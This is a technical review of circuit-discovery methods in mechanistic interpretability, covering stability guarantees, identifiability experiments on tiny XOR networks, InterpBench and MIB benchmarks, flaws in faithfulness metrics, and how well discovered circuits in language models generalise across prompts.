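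However, a circuit that is right 94% of the time does not reproduce the behaviour of a network that is right 7% of the time. The accuracy for each class counts only images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. These results may show that the circuits contain useful features, but they aren't evidence of faithfulness.

The size of the guarantee also varies a lot. For images, $r$ was 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50. For language, $r$ ranged from 8 to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. The largest values required $p = 0.99$, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. To pass, a component has to be useful for almost any single prompt. This is a reasonable test of stability, but it could exclude components that matter only for some prompts.

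By reusing computations between runs, Anani and colleagues completed 1,000 runs in about 2.4 times the time of one ordinary run. But stability is a limited goal, because a discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

### Fast methods without guarantees

Yin and colleagues' CircuitLasso gives up guarantees for speed. It runs the model once on each input, stores the activations, and never intervenes. It then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the edges of the circuit.

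Yin and colleagues report that the method finds circuits about as accurate as those from EAP-IG on a benchmark, with a fraction of the computation. They applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters and to sparse autoencoder features.

Standard algorithms can get as close as a researcher likes to the regression's optimal value, so in that sense the search is easy. But a good linear prediction of one component from another doesn't show that the first depends on the second, because both may depend on something the researcher left out. Yin and colleagues describe the linear model as a stand-in for the network's real computation and acknowledge that methods which optimise faithfulness directly offer guarantees that theirs doesn't.

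A researcher could run the certification procedure of Anani and colleagues on top of CircuitLasso to identify the edges that don't depend on a few particular examples. She would still have to ablate the rest of the network to find out whether those edges matter to the model's output.

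## Controlled experiments: small networks and circuits known in advance

Someone searching for a circuit also has to recognise the right one. The complexity proofs don't cover this, because in them any small enough circuit that reproduces the output is a correct answer. It is hard to study in a large language model, where nobody knows the true circuit and there are far too many candidates to list. Researchers have therefore experimented on networks so small that they can list every candidate, and on networks they trained to contain a circuit they chose.

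### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets the field's usual standards. They trained very small perceptrons to compute logic functions, then listed the explanations that met those standards. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

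Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. An explanation of the network has two parts. The algorithm is a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the location is the set of neurons that carry out each step. Researchers can look for either one first.

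In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call *where-then-what*, researchers first locate a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then went through each of these 85 layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched the activations of its neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

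In the *what-then-where* strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might be running. One way to compute XOR is to check that A or B is 1, check that they aren't both 1, and require both conditions. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain neuron represents "A or B". She runs the network on A = 0, B = 0, but copies in that neuron's activation from a run on A = 0, B = 1. In the algorithm, the same swap changes "A or B" from 0 to 1 and leaves "not both" at 1, so the answer becomes 1. If the network's output also becomes 1, the neuron passes this test. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements in the network that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

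A second network with the same architecture shows where some of these numbers come from. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when a single input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To read the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the neuron counts as on. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0. With a cut-off of −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1. Both gates are consistent with the activations. Choices like this one gave a single circuit in this network 24 interpretations.

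This makes the totals a bit less alarming than they look. The neuron's activation goes down as the number of 1s goes up, and that description would cover both readings. They conflict only because Méloux and colleagues require each neuron to stand for one logic gate. The same goes for some of the algorithms. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network, but two of them, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. Perfect circuits also don't have to be minimal, so a circuit is counted twice if it still works with a useless neuron added.

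Some of the ambiguity remains despite these objections. In the second network, either of two first-layer neurons could serve as "A or B" in the first formula, and both got a perfect score. More data wouldn't help to choose between them, because XOR has only four possible inputs and, apart from the small random noise the team added, every perfect circuit already matches the network on all of them. Even in a network this small, a global match, which is the hardest kind to find in a large network, doesn't single out one explanation.

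### How the counts change with size and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random starting weights, logic functions and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the where-then-what strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. The where-then-what figures are also underestimates, because the team only examined circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Under 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

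By contrast, training a network on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions. Beyond that, the number did not change significantly. A plausible reason is that a network trained on more functions has fewer neurons available for each one.

Other changes to training made less difference than one might expect:

| Change | Where-then-what | What-then-where |
|---|---|---|
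| Training to a much lower error | no clear change, except fewer explanations at the highest error tested | slightly fewer algorithms |
| Adding noise to the training inputs | 28.6 circuits instead of 52.3 on average, but 285,000 interpretations in total instead of 107,000 | no significant change |
| Showing some inputs more often than others | more circuits and more interpretations in total | no significant change |

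The team even found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic function, so the ambiguity doesn't seem to be a sign of unfinished training.

They also tried a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all its circuits, but its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

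Language models are much bigger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform far more tasks, which should reduce it. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, so it is hard to say what they imply for language models. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why. That seems fair, since even the networks trained on six functions had many explanations left.

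### When any algorithm fits

The XOR experiment assigned each step of an algorithm to its own group of neurons. This is often too strict for larger models, which can spread one variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, introduced a more flexible search called distributed alignment search. An alignment pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network and gives a rule for reading off its value. The rules for inputs and outputs follow from how people use the network, but researchers have to discover the rules for the steps in between. To find them, distributed alignment search rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, replaces the values of some coordinates with those from another input, and converts the result back. A training procedure adjusts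 the coordinates until the network's responses match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

The original method uses a linear change of coordinates, which is essentially a rotation. The definition of a match doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

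1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some activation of that layer would produce that output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. A flexible enough function can then map them to whatever value the algorithm would have computed at that step. After a swap, it can map the result back to activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer, so the function implements the algorithm whether or not the network does.

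Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. They used indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm that checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. They looked for this algorithm in four Pythia language models, but only the versions with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm also matched the two smaller models, which could not do the task. It reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

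Two details make that result less damaging to the what-then-where strategy than it looks. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, so the perfect scores reflect overfitting to particular names. A researcher can detect this by holding some names back. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, and training may fail to find it. On a different task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at around 50% however flexible the map was, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

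The obvious remedy is to restrict the map to linear functions. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, which is how a good measure should behave. But networks seem to store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Researchers who allow more complex maps have no principled place to stop. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they admit that they can't formally justify the intuition that the linear results are the right ones. A high score means little unless the researcher also reports how flexible the map was and whether it worked on new kinds of input.

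### Useful without being unique

One possible reply to all of this, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that explanations don't have to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do that equally well. They mention a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that its interventions can switch on a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicted and controlled the network's behaviour. A less contentious example comes from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

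Whether the reply works depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 perfect circuits would do for pruning the XOR network, but a linguist who finds two incompatible algorithms with perfect scores still doesn't know which one a model uses. For safety, it matters which explanation is right if two of them agree on every tested input but disagree on an untested one.

When explanations disagree in this way, researchers can test the input on which they differ. The comparison with mechanics only holds for explanations that predict the same result on every possible test, and many of the XOR explanations probably don't. They predict the same outputs, but if one places "A or B" in the first neuron and another places it in the third, they should predict different results for some more elaborate intervention, such as changing both neurons at once. The experiments show that the usual tests are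 too weak to choose between explanations, but they don't show that no test could.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity would settle which explanation to accept. They ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They are more hopeful about stricter standards that require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the proposed circuit, and about checking each explanation against several independent criteria.

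### Networks built around a known circuit

Listing every candidate is impossible once a network has more than a handful of neurons. Another way to check a discovery method is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. The tool Tracr makes such networks by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. However, the compiled networks are very different from trained networks, with most of their weights and activations at zero, so a method could do well on them but poorly on trained ones.

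Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, use the compiled network as a template instead. They train a new transformer, with a more ordinary architecture, to work the same way inside:

1. They match each component in the template's circuit with a component of the new network.
2. During training, they copy the activations of matched components from one input to another, in both networks at once, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
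3. They also copy the activations of components outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the new network's output.
4. A separate penalty for wrong answers keeps the network good at the task itself.

An earlier version of this training lacked step 3. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit often affected the output, so the network didn't have the circuit it was meant to have. Adding step 3 made these effects small. The resulting network's weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than Tracr's weights were.

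The collection contains 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. In the original evaluation, Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on 16 of them. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the circuit's edges above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time by intervention, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep by gradient descent. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, but EAP-IG, which averages slopes over several points, did about as well as ACDC.

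Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. But they tested only 16 networks, so the statistical test could easily have missed a modest difference, and it's safer to say that they found no clear difference. The ranking may also be partly due to how they made the networks. Training to perfect agreement left very small gradients, which could handicap methods like plain EAP that rely on gradients.

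These networks are easier to analyze than real ones in at least two ways. Each runs a single small algorithm, while a language model does many tasks with the same components. Their training also penalizes backups outside the circuit, because a backup would keep the output the same after a swap that should change it. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and GPT-2 small does have backup heads. A method that fails on InterpBench is therefore unlikely to be reliable on a language model, but a method that succeeds might still fail there.

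There is also some doubt about how well the circuits are known. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages or with values from other inputs has almost no effect, but setting some of them to zero does. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely the true ones, although it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. Which components belong to the known circuit therefore depends partly on which intervention one trusts.

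### Comparing methods on language models

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, adding and subtracting numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a given variable. A private test set, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data, makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

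Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, the main scores measure faithfulness. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the answer that would be right on the counterfactual input, the altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

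where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing gets 0, and one that matches the full network gets 1. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, so that the choice of a single size doesn't decide the result.

Mueller and colleagues then compute two scores, because they think researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve of $f$ as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits had $f = 1.3$ at every size would have a ratio of 1.3 and a distance of 0.3, while one whose circuits had $f = 0.9$ at every size would have a ratio of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1. The first method finds parts that are good at the task, and the second finds parts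 that behave more like the model. Leaving out the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the right name, would tend to make a circuit better at the task but less like the model.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as EAP and its relatives, and methods that learn which components to keep. In the other track, which tested how well methods isolate a chosen variable, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. That is disappointing for the many researchers who have adopted such features, although the track did not test how easy the features are to read.

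Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. As of November 2025, the leading entries were refinements of EAP-IG:

- The *hybrid ensemble* averages the edge scores from four methods: plain EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that learns which edges to keep, starting from EAP-IG's scores.
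- *Stable edge selection* (a descriptive name for an entry that combined three techniques) starts from the observation that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some examples and negative on others. It drops edges whose sign keeps changing, reserves a share of the circuit for the most positive edges, and chooses the final set by solving an optimisation problem.

The table compares them with two standard methods on the three pairs of task and model for which all four methods have scores. "Qwen" is a model with half a billion parameters, and "choice" is the multiple-choice task.

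| Method | Distance: IOI, GPT-2 | Distance: IOI, Qwen | Distance: choice, Qwen | Ratio: IOI, GPT-2 | Ratio: IOI, Qwen | Ratio: choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Stable edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

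Choosing edges at random gives a distance of about 0.7, so all these methods do better than chance. But the new entries barely improve on the distances from EAP-IG, which left little room for improvement on these tasks. Stable edge selection did badly in one case, with a distance of 0.45 on the multiple-choice task in Llama, where plain EAP got 0.09. The hybrid ensemble has scores only for the three combinations in the table. The leaderboard is still open, so the order may have changed.

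The hybrid ensemble's ratio of 2.43 means that, on average across sizes, its circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 small does. The circuits therefore reproduce the model's behaviour poorly, even though they may be good at the task.

The benchmark also includes an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit, where the results are less encouraging. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81 at ranking the circuit's edges above the rest. Both have a distance of only 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small. The two models are too different for a strict comparison, but these results suggest a method can find circuits that behave much like the model and still be wrong about many of the edges.

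### Whether the scores pick the better circuit

If researchers use faithfulness scores both to find a circuit and to evaluate it, a flaw in the scores affects both steps. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) raised this worry early on in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, which found that the scores changed a lot with seemingly unimportant details of how researchers ablate the rest of the network. They argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. In an IOI example from Mueller and colleagues, if the counterfactual prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

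Fixed counterfactual inputs, such as those in the 2025 benchmark, make scores comparable between methods but don't show that the right circuits score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. For each pair, they asked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts.

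They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They measured behaviour by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, except in the task of continuing a sentence with a later year, where they counted valid years. They call it a misranking when one circuit scores better on faithfulness and the other scores better on behaviour.

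Geng and colleagues first tested circuits they had made themselves, to rule out the discovery method as a cause of misrankings. They started with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks, then replaced part of each circuit, from one component up to 75% of it, with components from outside it. Misrankings occurred on all 14 tasks, even when both measures used activations from other prompts as replacements. On the four language-model tasks, between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits were misranked.

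They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. Edge-SP in the table is a version of subnetwork probing that works on edges. The middle columns give the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks for each kind of replacement in the faithfulness test. The last column gives the average difference in behaviour, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

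| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

Resampling gives the fairest test, with rates of 13.2% to 24.4%, because the measure of behaviour also uses resampling. On the InterpBench networks, the same rates ran from 2.5% to 16.2%. Other ways of scoring faithfulness didn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of about 16,000 comparisons on the language-model tasks, the worse circuit did better on all three of the different scores.

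However, the losses under resampling are usually small. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference when counting misrankings, so some of the reversals may be noise. But among the edited circuits on the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least five points. With zero ablation, 10,607 of 16,234 did, which is another good reason to avoid it.

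Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit normally receives from the rest of the network, so a circuit may score highly because it works well with the replacement signals rather than because it does what the model normally does. To test this, they chose 100 pairs with a difference of at least half a percentage point that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the intact model's signals on the connections outside them. In 96 cases, some restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

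This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause of misranking. The team tried up to 50 restorations on each pair, which gave the order many chances to flip. However, they counted a success only if the same restoration also worked on new prompts. How much the 96 cases prove depends on how easily the same procedure could overturn a correct ranking.

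The standard of "better" is also open to question. Geng and colleagues judge a circuit's behaviour by running it with the rest of the network ablated, since there is no other way to run a circuit on its own. Their standard therefore also depends on an intervention, which could introduce the distortion they describe. When faithfulness under mean ablation disagrees with behaviour under resampling, someone who trusts mean ablation could say that the standard is wrong and the score is right. Geng and colleagues offer some support for their choice. The known InterpBench circuits agree with the full models on at least 97% of answers, and agreement generally falls as more of a circuit's components are swapped for others. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation agrees with its model only 34% of the time, so either that circuit is poor or the standard underrates it.

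Even when both measures use resampling, they can rank circuits differently, and it isn't always obvious which ranking to trust. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness, because its KL divergence from the model is about 0.001, compared with about 0.8 for the second. The second scores better on behaviour, because its top answer is the same as the model's. For someone who wants to know how the model works, the first circuit is arguably the better copy, because it also gives the two names nearly equal probabilities.

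Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without containing the model's mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour. They don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals might supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself. They leave open how to measure what a circuit does on its own without changing the conditions it normally works in.

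## Repeated measurements: whether circuits in language models stay the same and generalise

Researchers have usually reported a circuit after one search on one dataset. If the circuit explains how a model does a task, repeating the search on similar prompts should give much the same explanation, and the circuit should still work on reworded prompts. Since 2024, several teams have checked this by repeating the search or by testing circuits on new kinds of prompt.

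### Three tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues ran an early check on six published circuits. Two belonged to Tracr networks, so the right answer was known. Two belonged to GPT-2 small, for indirect object identification (IOI) and for continuing a sentence with a later year. The other two came from tiny transformers: an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. Each circuit faced three tests:

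- *Equivalence*: The circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. It fails if the share is clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: After the circuit is knocked out, the scores of the remaining network should have no detectable statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the team had added to it.

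The Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the Python circuit passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 small circuits failed all three.

The equivalence test is a strange standard because it ignores how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 above it on half of the prompts and 5 below it on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the data don't show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

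The minimality results are more informative. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the IOI circuit contributed something, but they tested whole heads rather than edges, and they could remove other heads first to reveal a head's contribution.

The circuits were still far better than chance. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than most random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because a random circuit does badly if it misses even one crucial edge. If a task needs 20 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains all 20 only 12% of the time.

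### Interpretability illusions

These tests used the same kinds of prompt that researchers had used to find the circuits. A circuit can do well on those prompts and fail on others, a problem that Friedman and colleagues (2024) described as an interpretability illusion. Anani and colleagues summarise that work as showing that an explanation can appear faithful on the data it came from but fail to generalise. The illusion arises when a researcher replaces a network with a simplified version that is easier to understand, checks that the two agree on familiar data, and then assumes that an explanation of the simplified version also holds for the original.

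An accurate explanation of a simplified network can fail to explain the original. For example, a network that checks whether brackets close properly might be able to track ten open brackets at once, while a researcher's test strings have at most three open at a time. She simplifies the network by discarding every direction in its activations that barely varies on these strings. The simplified network agrees with the original on all of them, and she can easily read it as a counter that goes up to three. But on a string with five brackets open at once, the original is right and the simplified network is wrong.

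A circuit is also a simplified network, because the researcher ablates the components that seemed not to matter on a particular dataset. Testing it on more prompts of the same kind won't reveal whether it fails to match the full network on other kinds, so she has to test those too.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the effect of patching edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with the activation from a corrupted prompt $x'$. The researcher wants to know the average effect over all prompts that belong to the task,

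$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e, x, x')],$$

but has only a sample, so she estimates it with the sample average and then keeps the edges that score highest. The last step can turn small errors into visible differences. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge with a score of 0.101 is in the circuit and one with 0.099 is out, and another sample could easily reverse them.

Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small for each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean. So an edge's importance differs from prompt to prompt, and the approximation adds noise. But averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Variation between prompts is therefore most damaging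 when many edges have scores close to the cut-off.

The team then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using altered datasets for the IOI, later-year and subject–verb agreement tasks. They compared pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

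| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Paraphrasing changed circuits least in these averages, although later papers, including the one by Anani and colleagues, cite this study as evidence that it changes them a lot. But the rows don't cover the same tasks, because the team didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, a task whose circuits were often poor. Resampling changed circuits much more than new prompts did, which is odd because, in theory, averages from two resampled datasets should differ about as much as averages from two new datasets of the same size. Something else in the set-up probably contributed.

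Changing the method's settings had larger effects. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges and another returned 10. The two circuits shared three of 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36 (10/28), so the difference in size explains only part of the low overlap.

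Some of these comparisons are less worrying because the circuits match the model poorly. The later-year circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts in most settings, but the IOI circuits in the same model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with it on at least 69%. Circuits that inaccurate shouldn't be accepted as the mechanism, so it matters less that they differ between settings.

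Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. The average for resampling in their own experiments was well below that. They caution that although unstable results would be expected if many circuits are equally good, as in the tiny XOR networks, such results could also come from small samples or poor approximations.

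### Noise from the method and differences between prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) try to separate these causes in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They trace some of the instability to how EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies an average slope by the total change in an activation, so it gives every step from the corrupted prompt to the original the same weight, even if the activation barely changes in one step and changes a lot in the next.

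Suppose a metric rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat. Over three steps, the activation goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 1, then to 3. The slopes at the start of the steps are 1, 1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies their average, two thirds, by the total change of 3 and gets 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each slope by the change during its own step:

$$1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 2 = 1.$$

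When a function is a sum of separate branches, the score underlying the CEAP method provably ranks the branches by the true effect of patching each one. The score behind EAP-IG doesn't always do this.

A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models and three tasks, using four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. At similar levels of faithfulness, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Better estimation can therefore reduce how much circuits vary from one sample to another.

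Some differences between circuits come from the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. This seems to contradict a 2025 study that found high overlap when prompts were paraphrased, but that study compared circuits from whole datasets and didn't paraphrase this task.

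Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways, and so can't reliably predict what steering the circuit will do on an unfamiliar phrasing. Training models to be sparse, which tends to give more compact circuits, didn't clearly help. But their conclusion goes further than the overlap results support, because two sets of edges can be almost completely different and still carry out the same algorithm.

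They are less worried when a circuit's faithfulness score looks terrible on a few individual prompts. The score divides the circuit's response by the model's, so it can become very large when the model barely responds. If switching from a corrupted prompt to the original changes the model's metric by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.88, the ratio is 1.1. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.10, the ratio is 5, although the gap is 0.08 in both cases.

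### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Overlap compares the parts of two circuits. A more direct test is to take a circuit found on one kind of prompt and run it on another, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) do in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

The first experiment deliberately mixed two tasks: addition and entity binding, in which a model reads what is in each box and then has to name the object in a given box. Faithfulness was scored on a scale where the full model gets 1 and a fully ablated network gets 0. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

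Of the circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would have thought that the circuit was a single mechanism for everything in the dataset. Existing methods average over the whole dataset before choosing edges, so they always return one circuit, even if the model used several mechanisms.

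Rai and colleagues then asked whether this could happen within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on related variants. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s test prompts, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

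The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one of the entity-binding results, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object in the list transferred poorly to questions about the eighth. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on the first set of questions but only 0.27 on the second. Suppose the full model favours the right object over a particular wrong one by 4 points, and the fully ablated network favours the wrong one by 4. The faithfulness scale from 0 to 1 then covers 8 points. A faithfulness of 0.93 corresponds to a preference for the right object of $-4 + 0.93 \times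 8 = 3.44$ points, which is close to the full model's. A faithfulness of 0.27 corresponds to $-4 + 0.27 \times 8 = -1.84$, so the circuit would favour the wrong object.

The drop of 0.66 is the difference between one circuit's scores on two sets of questions. The formal test instead compares two circuits on the same questions, which is fairer because every circuit might do worse on the eighth object. If the circuit for the eighth object scored, say, 0.90 on its own questions, the shortfall would be 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63.

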